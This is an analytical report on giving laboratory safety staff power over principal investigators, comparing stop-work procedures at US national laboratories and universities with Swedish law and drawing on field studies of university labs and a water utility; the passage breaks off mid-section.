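# Stop-work authority, safety representatives, committees and reporting lines: ways to give safety staff power over researchers

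## Why safety staff have little power over researchers

Research laboratories use infectious organisms, radioactive materials and chemicals that catch fire on contact with air. The universities, hospitals, companies and government institutes that run them employ safety staff to protect people and to keep the organisation within the law. In most of these places the safety staff advise and inspect, while the scientists who run the laboratories decide how the work is done. Those scientists usually have more standing than the safety staff and bring in much of the money. Organisations have tried to correct this imbalance by giving people the right to halt dangerous work, appointing safety representatives from among the researchers, placing safety professionals inside departments, setting up safety committees, or changing whom the safety office reports to. Companies that build advanced AI models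 face a version of the same problem with their own safety staff. Whether any of these measures helps depends on why the safety staff lacked power in the first place, and the best evidence on that comes from university laboratories.

### Who answers for safety, and who only advises

A principal investigator, or PI, is the scientist who runs a research laboratory, raises its money and answers for its conduct. In a university the PI is normally a professor, often with tenure, a post that the university can take away only in unusual circumstances. Bench researchers, who include graduate students, postdoctoral researchers, technicians and sometimes a lab manager, work under the PI. They do most of the hands-on work with hazardous materials and depend on the PI for their pay, degrees or next job. The department head, usually a fellow professor, ranks above the PI and below the deans and senior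 administrators.

Safety staff sit in a separate, administrative branch. Most belong to the central environmental health and safety (EHS) office, which oversees hazards and legal compliance. Biosafety officers are responsible for safety in work with biological materials. Gillum, a biosafety officer for 28 years, estimated in *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the United States has only a few thousand biosafety professionals. In 1979 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of biomedical research, issued one of the first official descriptions of the role, which Gillum quotes. In that description, the officer's "principal function" was to advise the PI, the biosafety committee and the laboratory workers.

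NIH attaches biosafety guidelines to its grants, and their central clause, quoted in the University of Portland's *Conducting Research*, makes the principal investigator (PI) "responsible for full compliance" on behalf of the institution. The PI must also supervise the safety performance of laboratory staff and report significant problems in writing to the biosafety officer, according to the University of South Carolina's *Principal Investigator Responsibilities*. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) explains that a PI who wants to change the research must notify the officer and get approval before starting. The officer therefore gets much of their information about a laboratory from the PI who runs it.

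These rules may soon change. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the guidelines, which cover genetically engineered material, with a policy that covers all biohazards and gives biosafety committees a stronger role. According to NIH's summary (2026), the draft would also require each institution to give a written assurance that it will comply.

There is a decent argument for making the PI responsible for safety, since the PI chooses the experiments, hires the people and controls the budget. If a safety office took over that responsibility, the PI would have a reason to stop thinking about safety. But the arrangement leaves the people who know the safety rules best without the power to give orders, and it relies on the PI wanting their advice.

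### Eastern University

Much of the close-up research on this problem comes from one private research university in the eastern United States, which the researchers call by the pseudonym Eastern University. Eastern had more than 500 laboratories, and for about fifty years it left safety to groups of specialists (in radiation, biosafety, chemical exposure and so on) who largely managed themselves.

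In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Eastern's campus for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations of environmental law. Huising and Silbey report in *Governing the gap* that both the agency and the university regarded all but one of these as minor, and that Eastern had no history of spills, leaks or toxic emissions. But the inspectors were troubled that they could not work out who was responsible for what. One laboratory was a model of good practice, while another also had no accidents but could not show what it did to prevent them.

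Eastern settled through a consent decree, a negotiated agreement in which it admitted no violation. It promised to design a management system for laboratory safety within five years and to publish the design for others to use. Such a system is a set of written roles, procedures, training courses, inspections and databases that an organisation is supposed to use to monitor and correct its own conduct.

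The new system moved responsibility for compliance from the specialists to the scientists. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, describe a chain of responsibility from the PI through the department head and the deans to the university's senior administrators. The EHS office, with more than fifty staff, was outside the chain and had a supporting role. Each PI had to sign a list of responsibilities. In each laboratory, a student, postdoctoral researcher or technician served as safety representative and checked the laboratory weekly, and a team of safety professionals inspected it twice a year. Penalties escalated from a conversation to the closure of a laboratory.

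Departments hired EHS coordinators, safety professionals who oversaw the laboratories of one department or a few small ones. At first, the coordinators had some laboratory experience but no deep training in particular hazards, and most of the specialists saw them as interlopers and ignored them as much as possible. The coordinators reported to department heads, who paid little attention unless something went wrong. The written tools didn't help much either. One question was whether chemicals were stored appropriately when not in use, but "appropriately" was not defined, and "not in use" could have meant five minutes or a few hours.

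### Status, opacity and loose coupling

Huising and Silbey give three reasons why academic laboratories escape rules and warnings: faculty have professional status, scientific work is opaque to outsiders, and policy is only loosely linked to practice.

Researchers' status comes partly from deference to their expertise and partly from money. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) points out that research grants help pay for a university's basic functions, and that its reputation rests on the scientists who win them. An inspector who annoys one of these scientists has little to bargain with. Gillum recalls learning as a graduate student that the person with authority to shut a laboratory in theory was often not the person who could do it in practice, and that tenured professors tended to be treated more leniently than other staff.

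Laboratories differ in their methods and habits even within one department, and an outsider who walks through may not know what is in the freezer. In 2002, when new federal rules required institutions to declare whether they held certain dangerous agents, biosafety officers across the country had to ask researchers to look, because nobody had a central record. At the University of New Hampshire, where Gillum then worked, the search turned up anthrax, plague and ricin, among other things. Gillum also describes a researcher who left part of a plague project off the registration forms, which the review committee discovered only by questioning the researcher.

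"Loose coupling" is a term from organisation theory for parts of an organisation that respond to each other only weakly. It benefits science because each laboratory can adapt to its own work, and a breakdown in one does not bring down the rest. But it also means that a rule made centrally may change little in the laboratories. Auditors who examined Eastern's finished management system found that its design was fully compliant, but that many of the faculty knew little about it. At UCLA in 2008, university inspectors told a professor that people in his laboratory were not wearing lab coats. Two months later, a fire there fatally burned a technician who was not wearing one.

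A facilities coordinator at Eastern, half joking, described how the new system would handle a complaint. The safety representative speaks to the person at fault and then, if that fails, to the PI, who says "don't bother me". The EHS coordinator and then the department head try, and both get the same answer. The complaint then goes to the department's safety committee, which he called "all powerful". Huising and Silbey took this as irony because the committee consisted of faculty members who also did not want to be bothered.

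The scientists also had a complaint that deserves some weight. Many of the faults that inspectors kept finding were broken eyewash stations, damaged fume hoods or overcrowding, which the PI could not fix without the university's facilities office, and that office was well behind with its work. A PI can therefore be responsible for a violation without being able to correct it.

### Formal and relational authority

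Safety staff need more than the right to give orders, which a university could grant with a memo. Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, explains why by distinguishing formal from relational authority. Formal authority is the right to give orders that comes with a position, normally backed by some ability to reward or punish. Relational authority is the ability to get people to comply willingly, and staff build it through repeated dealings with the people they oversee.

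Safety staff often have some formal authority. At Eastern, for example, a laboratory needed an internal licence to work with biological or radioactive materials, and safety specialists managed the applications. But formal authority does not let safety staff control how researchers work from day to day. An officer can require gloves and goggles and watch everyone put them on, but does not know whether they keep them on after the officer leaves.

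Huising contrasts the relationship between safety staff and researchers with the one between, say, a doctor and a patient. A patient chooses the doctor, wants the advice and expects to benefit from it. A PI did not choose the biosafety officer, cannot dismiss the officer, and may find that the advice solves the university's problem but takes up the laboratory's time. The officer also depends on the researchers, because an officer they ignore looks ineffective to management, whereas a doctor whose patients ignore advice still has patients. Formal authority alone does not determine how much power safety staff have. Two groups of specialists at Eastern had much the same mandate over the same 71 laboratories, yet researchers complained repeatedly to management about one group and never about the other.

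### Funding, tenure and recorded violations

Basbug and colleagues tried to measure the effect of rank directly. They used inspection records from 2006 to 2010 for 236 laboratories in nine departments of a large research university. Tenured PIs ran 182 of the laboratories and untenured PIs ran 54. Inspectors recorded 5,057 violations, which ranged from untidiness to mishandled chemical waste, faulty fume hoods and missing protective equipment. Each laboratory had the same inspection team throughout, and all inspectors used the same protocol, so a change of inspector or checklist cannot explain any pattern in the violations. Basbug and colleagues also conducted 105 interviews with EHS coordinators and central safety staff.

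The average laboratory had 6.6 violations a year. Laboratories under tenured PIs had about 2.3 more than those under untenured PIs, and the gap grew to 2.9 after adjusting for the PI's age, sex, background and publications, the number of people in the laboratory, the department and the year. This might be surprising, since pressure to publish could tempt untenured scientists to cut corners.

PIs with more research funding tended to have more violations. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of a PI's annual funding was 0.66, so doubling the funding is associated with only about 0.46 more violations a year (0.66 × ln 2), roughly 7 per cent of the average. A tenfold difference in funding, which is possible between a new laboratory and a famous one, corresponds to about 1.5 more violations a year.

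Basbug and colleagues seem too generous in counting their hypothesis about tenure as confirmed. When they added funding to the same calculation, the tenure coefficient fell from 2.9 to −0.8 and was no longer statistically significant. Tenured PIs have more funding, which may explain the apparent effect of tenure. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because missing funding data also cut the sample from 170 laboratories to 153.

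The evidence on funding is stronger, though still not firm. A PI with a large budget may differ from other PIs in ways that no one recorded, so the researchers also ran a fixed-effects analysis, which compares each laboratory with itself in other years. The coefficient was 0.80, but only marginally significant (p < 0.10, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The result was clearer when they sorted laboratories by funding rank. A laboratory had 5.6 more violations in years when it was among the university's best-funded 5 per cent than in years when it was below the median. That estimate depends on laboratories whose rank changed a lot, and there may not have been many.

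It is also unclear what the extra violations mean. The study has no data on injuries. A rich laboratory probably has more equipment and chemicals for an inspector to find fault with, and the study controlled for the number of people but not for the quantity of hazardous material. Huising and Silbey note that laboratories often become crowded when a PI wins more funding than the university has space for. Some of the association between money and violations could therefore come from laboratory growth rather than arrogance.

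The interviews are the better evidence that status matters, because they show what happened after an inspection. Basbug and colleagues sort the PIs' reactions into denying that the rules were relevant, disputing the findings, and delegating the repairs to a student or lab manager without supervising them. One coordinator emailed a list of findings to a PI, whose response amounted to "Who is this guy". Another called a professor with a prestigious chair "sort of untouchable". A third dealt with a laboratory that had the same findings for several years, until the department's safety committee stepped in. The PI then said he had kept getting the findings but "didn't think they were important". These accounts come only from safety staff, since Basbug and colleagues did not interview PIs, and they concern a small minority of the faculty.

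Safety staff had some power even over this minority. A PI who failed repeated inspections eventually received a third letter, which threatened to close the laboratory and notify its federal funders, and that letter always got a response. Yet the researchers found no case in which the university had closed a laboratory for safety violations, although it had done so for financial misconduct and scientific fraud. In another case, the safety coordinator used relational authority instead of a threat. A department head had repeatedly skipped the annual safety training, so the coordinator made an appointment, sat down beside him and went through the course with him. He finished it and suggested better ways to handle biological waste, but getting one scientist through one course took two hours of the coordinator's time.

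### Several studies, one campus

Basbug and colleagues do not name their university, but it appears to be Eastern. It is in the same part of the country, and it also has a home-built management system designed to meet EPA requirements and an EHS coordinator for each department. They acknowledge the two National Science Foundation grants that supported Huising and Silbey's earlier work. In 2013, Huising and Silbey had announced that a long-term analysis of incidents at Eastern was under way.

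If that is right, the four studies amount to one detailed case, and their agreement is not replication. Eastern is still informative. Its leaders were committed to the new system and spent heavily on it, so indifference at the top does not explain the trouble its safety staff had. But a rich research university has unusually powerful PIs, and Basbug and colleagues accept that industrial laboratories could look different. Evidence from other campuses is mostly anecdotal. Gillum's recollections fit the pattern. So do remarks by safety practitioners discussing the 2013 paper, recorded in the ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety's *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*. One wrote that at Texas Tech University, before an accident there, individual oversight "often meant no oversight".

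Organisations strengthen safety staff in several ways, to make up for different things they lack. A right to halt work does little for staff who cannot see what goes on in a laboratory, because they first need to know that the work is dangerous. A committee can protect safety staff when they make unpopular decisions. Gillum was taught to use the biosafety committee so that an unwelcome decision would not seem to come from one person.

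| Device | How it works | What it is supposed to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-work authority | A recognised power to halt an activity on safety grounds without first getting a manager's consent | A veto |
| Safety representatives | Researchers or other workers take on safety duties for their colleagues alongside their main job | A voice for people at the bench |
| Embedded safety professionals | Safety staff spend the working day inside the group they oversee | Knowledge of the work |
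| Safety committees | Scientists and safety staff review plans and problems together | Protection for the individual officer |
| Reporting line to senior leadership | Safety staff answer to someone above the scientists they oversee | Access to leaders |

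## What authority to stop work means and who holds it

Many research institutions give stop-work authority, on paper, to everyone who works there. How much power this gives them depends on who may call a stop, what has to be wrong before they can, what happens next, and who has restart authority, the power to decide that the work may resume. Restart authority is easy to overlook, but if the PI can order an experiment to resume ten minutes after a technician halts it, the technician has only delayed the work.

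### Refusing a task, stopping a colleague and closing a laboratory

The weakest power of this kind is an individual's right to refuse dangerous work. In the United States, according to *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the law protects a worker who refuses a task only if four conditions all hold. The worker must have asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and must genuinely believe that the danger is imminent. A reasonable person would have to agree that someone could die or be seriously injured. There must also be too little time to get the hazard corrected through ordinary channels, such as an inspection. Even then, refusing protects only the person who refuses, and the PI may give the task to someone else.

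Authority to stop a colleague's work goes further than the right to refuse one's own. The US Energy Department's safety rule for the contractors that run its national laboratories, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), treats the two rights separately. Workers may decline their own task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious harm to them and that there is no time for normal channels. They may stop work when they find employees facing "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards". The right to stop work therefore covers danger to other people, and possibly danger that is serious but not imminent. But workers must follow their employer's approved procedure when they use it, so their power to stop work depends a good deal on what that procedure says.

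A safety officer's power to stop a laboratory's work belongs to the post, so the officer need not work there or be at risk. The University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2015, last revised January 2026) lets the Assistant Vice President of EHS, or a designee, order an immediate stop if a hazard could cause death, serious injury or significant damage. The order stands until the EHS office verifies that the laboratory has dealt with the problem. Department chairs and some other officials may also stop a laboratory for serious or continued rule-breaking. The assistant vice president settles any dispute over whether a case is serious enough. These powers give the office more formal authority than its counterparts elsewhere, which mostly advise.

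The University of Michigan gives students less authority to stop work. Everyone, including students and visitors, is responsible for suspending their own work if they think it is unsafe, but only "faculty and staff" have the authority to stop activities in general. A graduate student who sees a labmate doing something dangerous can raise the alarm but has no authority under the policy to stop the work, unless the university counts that student as staff.

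Other universities also give the power to safety staff, with different limits. Syracuse University's *Interim Research Laboratory Safety and Accountability Policy* (April 2025) allows the EHS office to close a laboratory before telling the department chair or the vice president for research if there is an immediate threat to life and property. The university may also change the locks to keep the PI out. At Ohio State University, the IBO (apparently the institutional biosafety officer) issues a stop-work order when a PI has not made required corrections, but must do so in cooperation with others.

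A research funder's stop-work order is a contractual power, distinct from the authority to stop work for safety. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work Order* contains the standard clause in US federal contracts. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, may halt all or part of the work for 90 days by written order and need not give a safety reason. Before the period ends, the officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work, and the contractor can claim extra time and costs. Under Brookhaven's *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority*, only the contracting officer may stop work for reasons unrelated to health, safety or the environment, but any Energy Department employee may stop work that presents an imminent danger.

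Safety stop-work authority can be confused with the stop-work orders that government agencies issue on research they fund. In April 2025 Cornell University announced that it had received more than 75 such orders from the Defense Department, according to Axios' *Trump admin. freezes Northwestern funding, issues stop-work orders for Cornell* (2025). Northwestern University received 100, according to Bloomberg Government's *Northwestern Hit With 100 Stop-Work Orders for Federal Projects* (2025). The Trump administration had signalled that it was pausing money to both universities over possible civil rights violations, which are unrelated to laboratory safety.

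### How five research institutions do it

Three Energy Department national laboratories publish detailed procedures for safety stops: Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California (Berkeley Lab), the SLAC accelerator laboratory at Stanford, and Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement research agency, and the Sanford Underground Research Facility in South Dakota also publish such procedures.

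The most detailed procedure is SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025), which has 22 steps. A worker who sees an imminent danger warns whoever is at risk and asks them to stop, without creating another hazard. The other person must stop safely, even if the hazard is only perceived, and then the two discuss it. If the danger turns out not to be imminent, they or the supervisor can resolve the issue and resume work.

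If the danger is imminent, the supervisor phones in a report, tells the division head and fills in a form. The building manager makes the equipment safe, and the news goes through the associate laboratory director to the laboratory director and the Energy Department's site office. To restart, the supervisor has to update the hazard controls and get agreement from the division head, a safety coordinator and the chief safety officer. The associate laboratory director then authorises the restart, and the building manager releases the area. Anyone who still objects can appeal to the associate laboratory director and the chief safety officer, who have both already approved the restart. The division head has to keep the completed form for only 90 days.

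NIST's *Stop Work* (2014, revised 2024) sets out different procedures depending on who stops the work. Staff who stop their own work tell their line manager, who assesses the concern. If the manager finds an imminent danger, the work needs a new or revised hazard review before it restarts. If not, the manager explains why and directs the staff to resume. Staff who still disagree can ask the Chief Safety Officer for an inspection, but the procedure does not require work to stay stopped in the meantime.

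NIST staff who see other people in danger are to instruct them to stop work. Until the 2024 revision, staff were only to urge them to stop. The change is not quite complete, because under the list of staff responsibilities they are still to "recommend" a stop to people on separate projects, although the same list requires everyone to comply with a co-worker's instruction to stop. If the people in danger carry on anyway, the next step is again to call the Chief Safety Officer.

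The safety office at NIST has a stronger power. Any member of that office who finds an imminent danger must issue an oral stop-work order, unless someone has already dealt with the danger and it is unlikely to recur. The Chief Safety Officer then lifts the order or replaces it with a written one that lists what has to change. Only the Chief Safety Officer can lift the written order. A line manager who can overrule a technician about a hazard therefore cannot overrule a safety officer about it.

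The 2019 version of Jefferson Lab's *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* distinguishes suspended work from a stop-work order. Work is suspended when everyone agrees on the remedy and is waiting for it. A stop-work order is for imminent danger, a risk that stays high after precautions, or a disagreement that the people involved cannot settle. The division manager, as line manager, investigates and authorises the restart in writing. Safety staff check the hazard analysis, and a safety officer attached to the division advises on the restart. The laboratory's Chief Operations Officer arbitrates disputes.

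Under Berkeley Lab's stop-work procedure, revised in June 2025, division management investigates a stoppage, and EHS staff help only if asked. But work cannot resume until the division and EHS both agree and have resolved any "differences of professional opinions". EHS can therefore block a restart even if it had no part in the investigation. The procedure is less clear about what justifies a stop. Its general policy covers any unsafe condition that could lead to injury, while its instructions tell people to stop work for imminent danger.

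Sanford has the broadest grounds for stopping work. The South Dakota Science and Technology Authority's *Stop Work Standard*, which governs the site, lets anyone stop work "regardless of severity". A change in the scope of the work or uncertainty about conditions is reason enough. Work resumes once everyone affected is satisfied with the remedy.

| Institution | Trigger | Who settles a dispute | Who may restart the work |
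|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | Imminent danger (the supervisor handles lesser stops) | Associate laboratory director and chief safety officer | Associate laboratory director and building manager, after three others agree |
| NIST, stop by staff | Imminent danger | Chief Safety Officer, through an inspection | Line manager |
| NIST, order by the safety office | Imminent danger | Chief Safety Officer | Chief Safety Officer |
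| Jefferson Lab | Imminent danger, high remaining risk or unresolved disagreement | Chief Operations Officer | Division manager, in writing |
| Berkeley Lab | Imminent danger, including to the public or the environment | No arbiter named | Division and EHS office together |
| South Dakota Science and Technology Authority (Sanford) | Any unsafe or uncertain condition | No arbiter named | Managers where required, once everyone affected is satisfied |

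### The Swedish rule

Swedish law gives the power to stop work to safety representatives, workers whom a local union (or, failing that, the employees) appoints to look after their colleagues' working conditions. Under chapter 6 of the Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act*, a representative may suspend work that poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health if the employer cannot or will not fix the problem at once. For someone working alone, as a researcher might be in a laboratory at night, it is enough that safety considerations demand a stop. Representatives may also halt work that an employer is continuing in defiance of a regulator's ban. They are not liable for any loss the stop causes, which removes one reason to hesitate before halting an expensive experiment.

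According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, a representative who stops work tells the employer, orally or in writing, that it has stopped and why, and keeps a written record. A form from the Swedish paper workers' union, Pappers (2024), includes questions about whether the representative spoke to management first and what management thought. According to the form, the stop applies even if the employer does the task personally.

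If the employer agrees that there is an immediate and serious danger, the employer and the representative fix the problem, and work resumes when the representative accepts that it is safe. They do not have to tell the regulator, the Swedish Work Environment Authority. An employer who disagrees has to call the Authority, which normally inspects on the same or the following day and sometimes decides by telephone. It either prohibits the work or allows it to restart immediately. Either side can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks. If the workplace has a principal safety representative, only that person can appeal for the workers.

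Student safety representatives in Sweden cannot suspend work. According to the 2023 wording of the law in *Section 17 of The Swedish Work Environment Act*, they represent people in post-secondary education, which would include many of those working in university laboratories. An ordinary safety representative can still step in when the work endangers an employee, but students who have only their own representative to turn to must use a slower complaints route, so, as at Michigan, the people with the least standing in the laboratory have the least power to stop work.

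In the United States the regulator has to persuade a judge before work can be stopped, whereas in Sweden a co-worker can stop the job and the regulator rules afterwards. Under the law reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger tells the workers and the employer, and recommends that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. If the court issues a temporary order without notice to the employer, the order lasts five days at most. The procedures at places like SLAC therefore provide a way to stop work quickly that the law does not.

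### Who has to act to end a stop

Stop-work rules differ in who has to escalate a disagreement about a stop. Suppose a researcher halts a procedure as too dangerous and the PI disagrees. Under the Swedish rule, once a safety representative has ordered the stop, the employer must get a ruling before work can resume. Under the NIST procedure for staff stops, the line manager can order the work to resume, and the researcher must call the Chief Safety Officer to challenge that decision.

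This matters a great deal in a laboratory where the PI controls the researcher's degree or next job. A researcher who has already annoyed the PI by calling a stop may not want to go over the PI's head as well. If the regulator in Sweden is slow, the work stays stopped for longer, whereas if an inspection at NIST is slow, people may be back at the bench, exposed to whatever the researcher was worried about.

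Some stops are mistaken, and a mistaken stop can spoil samples or waste months of preparation. Sweden limits this harm by having an outsider decide within about a day. Without a quick ruling, a stop that only the objector can end would be hard to defend. Sanford's rule might have this weakness, because one person who is never satisfied could hold up the work indefinitely. At Syracuse University, reopening a laboratory after a critical violation requires the agreement of the vice president for research, an associate dean and usually the department chair, as well as any relevant safety committee. The EHS office can close the laboratory quickly, but getting those people to agree to reopen it could take much longer.

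A laborious restart could also discourage people from calling a stop. Berkeley Lab deals with this by separating a formal stop from a pause. A researcher who is uneasy about a colleague's work can ask for a pause, and the two can talk it over and carry on without involving managers or EHS. This seems sensible for small doubts, but it depends on the two people agreeing, and a junior researcher may agree with a senior one for reasons other than safety.

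### Four cases

Most of these procedures set imminent danger as the threshold for stopping work, because a stop bypasses the person in charge. That is easiest to justify when waiting for that person, or for the usual complaint process, could get someone killed. Particular cases make it easier to judge how well this threshold suits a research laboratory.

Suppose that a fume hood, the ventilated cabinet that draws vapours away from the user, fails while a researcher is working with a highly toxic gas. This is imminent danger on any definition. OSHA's *Imminent Danger* explains that the threat must be immediate, but the damage to health can come later. Any of the five institutions would let the researcher or a colleague stop the work, and so would the Swedish rule if asking the employer did not fix the problem at once. Restarting is also straightforward, because someone can repair the hood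 and measure the airflow. A broken hood containing only a beaker of salt water would not qualify, because the danger depends on what is inside.

Chronic overcrowding is harder to address by stopping work. Too many people and too much equipment in one room make spills, collisions and blocked exits more likely, but the danger doesn't become imminent on any particular day. Workers also have plenty of time to complain through ordinary channels, which by itself rules out the American right to refuse work. Sanford's broad trigger might cover overcrowding, but whoever called the stop would have to halt most of the laboratory's work until the university found another room.

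Overcrowding calls for a slower power than stopping work. Under section 6a of the Government of Sweden's Act, a safety representative can make a formal request to the employer and, if the employer does not respond properly, ask the regulator to consider an order or prohibition. Student representatives can also do this. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Request for action on working conditions and working hours* says that asking the employer is normally enough.

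Syracuse University has a slower route to stopping work, based on a scale of violation levels. Research leaders or the department suspend research when the EHS office judges that an unsafe condition could quickly become critical, or when a laboratory has not fixed problems at the next level down within 30 days. On paper, a minor finding that a PI ignores could lead to a suspension in about 60 days, after 30 days at each of the two lower levels. The University of Michigan also allows stops for continued non-compliance. These rules cover persistent hazards that an imminent-danger trigger misses, but they work better when a PI is unwilling to fix a problem than when the PI is unable to, as is usually the case with overcrowding.

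Switching everything off can be the wrong response to a stop-work order, even when the danger is imminent enough to justify the order. For example, a safety officer might order a stop after seeing that the shield is missing from a chemist's experiment. If the chemist is partway through a reaction that gives off heat, and switches off the coolant pump and the stirring motor and leaves, the mixture could overheat and explode.

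The better procedures allow for this. NIST requires its safety staff to stop work "in a manner that does not increase the danger", and SLAC has the building manager put the equipment into a safe state. The American statute lets a court's order exempt people who must stay to remove the danger, keep a continuous process going or shut it down in an orderly way. But somebody has to decide how to stop safely, and the person who knows the reaction best is usually the chemist whose judgement is in question. An officer who does not understand the work can halt it but cannot end it safely alone. It would help if the original hazard review identified the points at which the experiment can safely stop, so that nobody has to work them out during a dispute.

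The last case is a new experiment whose danger is disputed. A PI plans to alter a virus and is confident that the change will not help it spread. A postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory thinks it might. Both are competent, and neither can yet know the result. Nothing has leaked and nobody is ill, so the postdoctoral researcher would struggle to show imminent danger. If the work has not begun, there may be nothing to stop. Jefferson Lab limits its stop-work programme to work in progress and leaves questions raised before work starts to planning. Swedish safety representatives have a right to take part in planning new methods, but cannot veto them.

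Stop-work powers also differ in whom they protect. The Swedish power protects employees, and the American right to refuse protects the worker who refuses. If the virus escaped, most of the people at risk might be outside the building. Berkeley Lab and the University of Michigan include danger to the public, but only if it is imminent or immediate.

Jefferson Lab comes closest to covering the dispute once work is under way, because it treats failure to resolve a hazard issue as grounds for a stop-work order. The postdoctoral researcher would only have to show that the two of them could not settle whether the virus was dangerous. Sanford's provision for uncertain conditions might work similarly. This kind of trigger seems better suited to research, where the worst hazards may be ones that nobody has met before. Someone still has to decide who is right, and a same-day inspection is unlikely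 to settle an open question in virology. At Jefferson Lab the Chief Operations Officer decides, but would have to rely on people who understand the experiment, and the PI is likely to be the most senior of them.

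## How often stop-work authority is used, and what prevents it

Stop-work authority prevents harm only if the people doing the work notice the danger, know that they may stop, and dare to do so. Work must then stay stopped until somebody fixes the hazard. A good written procedure can't make up for the failure of any of these conditions. Few studies have observed people stopping work, and those that exist come from other industries, but they can still help show which conditions are likely to fail.

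### The Swedish figures

In 2025, employers in Sweden asked the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) to rule on 112 stops by safety representatives, according to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*. That was up from 76 in 2024 and the highest figure since at least 2021.

Disputed stops are still rare. Unions reported a total of about 96,000 safety representatives, mostly for 2023, in figures collected for Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report to the government on how to recruit more of them. That is one disputed stop a year for roughly every 860 representatives. The true number of stops is higher, perhaps much higher, because an employer who agrees with a stop has no need to call the regulator. Representatives can also use a slower route and ask the regulator to order an improvement.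 This led to 469 cases in 2025, about four times the number of disputed stops.

The Authority carried out only 51 inspections in response to the 112 stops. In many cases it got the two sides to agree on a solution, and in some it decided from documents and telephone calls. Its figures do not include outcomes, so they do not show how often it upheld the representative.

The 112 cases are also limited evidence about laboratories. Education accounted for 19 of them, but that category presumably includes schools as well as universities. Across all industries, the most common grounds for a stop were threats or violence and the indoor environment.

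The closest thing to a count of stops at American universities comes from Basbug and colleagues, who found no safety closures at the one university they studied. That finding doesn't cover informal stops, such as a technician persuading a colleague to stop work. National laboratories might struggle to count their own stops, because SLAC doesn't have to keep its stop-work forms for long and two colleagues at Berkeley Lab can pause work informally without telling anyone else.

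A low count of work stoppages is hard to interpret because there may be few serious dangers, employers may fix them when asked, or people may be too frightened to stop work. To tell these apart, someone has to watch people at work or ask them.

### A water utility where crews often stop

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Havinga spent three months at a water utility and observed six maintenance crews, ten operators in all, as they repaired leaks and burst pipes. Some operators worked alone from a truck, and others worked in pairs with an excavator. They faced traffic, pressurised water, sewage and sometimes asbestos.

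These crews stopped work at least once on more than half of the days observed, and operators who worked alone handed over some or all of the work on almost half their jobs. An operator would call the scheduling office, hand back the job and explain what the next crew would need, and nobody asked for a justification. New operators swapped rules of thumb about which jobs to hand over as part of learning the trade.

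The reasons were mostly practical. Another crew had better tools or more people, the job would outlast the shift, or the repair would cut off customers' water around dinner time. The operators did not think of these as safety decisions, but many of the decisions probably made the work safer, since a tired operator with the wrong tools is more likely to get hurt.

Written procedures rarely led to a stop. Crews had to complete a checklist before certain hazardous jobs and were supposed to cancel the job if they could not meet a requirement. All but one crew said that at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible to meet. Some ticked the item anyway, some left it blank and some put a cross beside it, and then they did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that the next crew would have the same tools and face the same problem, so handing over the job would only delay it.

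Havinga saw one stop that matched a checklist. An operator found that a job was inside a rail corridor, so he called his supervisor and the scheduling office and told them it needed a rail observer. The checklist for rail work also required one, but he had not opened it. Unlike the impossible items, this requirement was one the company could meet by supplying an observer, and a crew could then do the same job more safely.

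The study's main lesson is therefore that people stop work more readily when they expect the hazard to be fixed before work resumes. The crews felt most pressure to carry on when a job was urgent and no other crew was free. Operators at the most remote depot, who tended to hear what became of cancelled jobs, were the most likely to mention the extra work that stopping created for colleagues.

Havinga and colleagues conclude that where stopping is already routine, workers are unlikely to need special training or a policy that permits them to stop. That may be right for this utility, but the study defined a stop very broadly, as any case in which a crew considered not finishing, or decided not to finish, a job at the assigned time with the usual people. An operator who readily hands back a job because it needs a bigger excavator may still hesitate to tell a supervisor that the supervisor's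 plan is dangerous. The company's supervisors also arranged which crews Havinga would visit, and the study did not test whether stops reduced accidents.

A study of ten operators cannot establish how often people stop work elsewhere, least of all in laboratories, but it does show that stopping need not be dramatic. Stopping may be harder in laboratories because an experiment may be one student's thesis and there may be nobody else to take it over, whereas any suitably equipped crew can fix a burst pipe. A university could copy part of the arrangement by, for example, providing a shared room with better containment for risky procedures or a trained technician to do the most hazardous step.

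### Seeing the danger and knowing the rule

Workers do not always recognise a danger, even when they are closest to it. The water crews had to inspect their vehicles before each shift, but some said they lacked the skill to judge whether parts were in good condition. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, a trade magazine article, points out that experienced workers can become so comfortable with a job that they no longer recognise its risks. Workers who do see a hazard may assume that someone else will deal with it. Some laboratory hazards are also invisible or, like the altered virus, disputed.

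Lack of awareness seems to be the smallest obstacle to using stop-work authority. The same article reports a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, an American consulting firm. Nearly all of them said that their workplace had a stop-work policy, yet more than 60 per cent said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. The article gives no details of how the firm chose its respondents, so the percentage is a rough guide at best. Still, the gap between having a policy and being willing to use it is very large, and publicising the policy more is unlikely to close it.

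### Daring to stop

The workers in the RAD Group's poll said they kept quiet because they feared being punished or ostracised, and some because they knew that if their department slowed down, another would have to speed up.

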